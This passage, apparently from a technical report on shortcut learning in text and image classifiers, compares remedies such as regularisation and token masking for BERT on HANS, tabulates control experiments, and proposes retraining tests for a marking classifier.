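The method in the last row applied a penalty to 1 per cent of the training data, pushing the scores of all answers, right or wrong, towards zero. The regions made no measurable difference to accuracy. Shrestha and colleagues explain that all these methods make the model fit its training data less closely, so it loses some of what it learned about which answers are common. In the version with human-chosen regions, training accuracy fell from 84.0 to 73.9 per cent, and accuracy on an ordinary test set fell from 64.4 to 61.3 per cent.

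This is regularisation, which means changing training to stop a model from fitting its data too closely. The penalty on large logits helped with the celebrity photographs without any information about which feature was the shortcut. Text classifiers may respond in the same way. Softened targets also discourage confidence, and masking hides part of the text from the model.

In *HuaSLIM*, Ren and Xiong (2023) compared five methods of identifying suspected shortcut tokens, masking the tokens and retraining BERT each time. All five methods raised accuracy on HANS, from 61.5 per cent to between 62.7 and 65.1 per cent. One method selected words by simulating how long people look at them, so it should have masked many words that matter to a reader, but it still raised accuracy to 64.0 per cent.

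None of these text-classifier studies reports retraining with random tokens. The nearest equivalents are as follows:

| Study | Control with wrong or random choices | Result of the control |
|---|---|---|
| Shrestha and colleagues | Random and unimportant picture regions | The whole gain remained |
| Du and colleagues | Shortcut degrees shuffled among examples | Half the gain on HANS remained, and accuracy on the hard set fell |
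| Wang and colleagues | Random reasoning segments | Almost no gain |
| Li and colleagues, Ren and Xiong, Cao and colleagues | None reported | |

In one variant, Li and colleagues stopped masking some very common words. Accuracy changed by at most 0.3 points on any test set, so the exact choice of tokens may not matter much.

### A repair for the marking classifier

A developer could remove the answer shortcut from a marking classifier without using attributions. The answer key already identifies the wrong answers, so the developer could train the classifier only on responses with correct answers. Correctness would then be the same for every response and couldn't help predict the label, leaving the explanations and the question as the main sources of information.

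If the new classifier found more of the 61 flawed-reasoning cases than the original BERT, at the same rate of false alarms, that would be good evidence that the answer shortcut had caused some of the misses. If it found no more, the more likely cause would be the shortage of flawed examples, which may also be why the five earlier remedies failed.

Testing the attributions would take two more classifiers, one retrained against the tokens that IG ranks highest and the other against random tokens from the same responses. Even 61 cases could be enough to show a clear difference. If the IG-guided classifier caught six cases that the other missed, and missed none that the other caught, a split that uneven would occur by chance about 3 per cent of the time.
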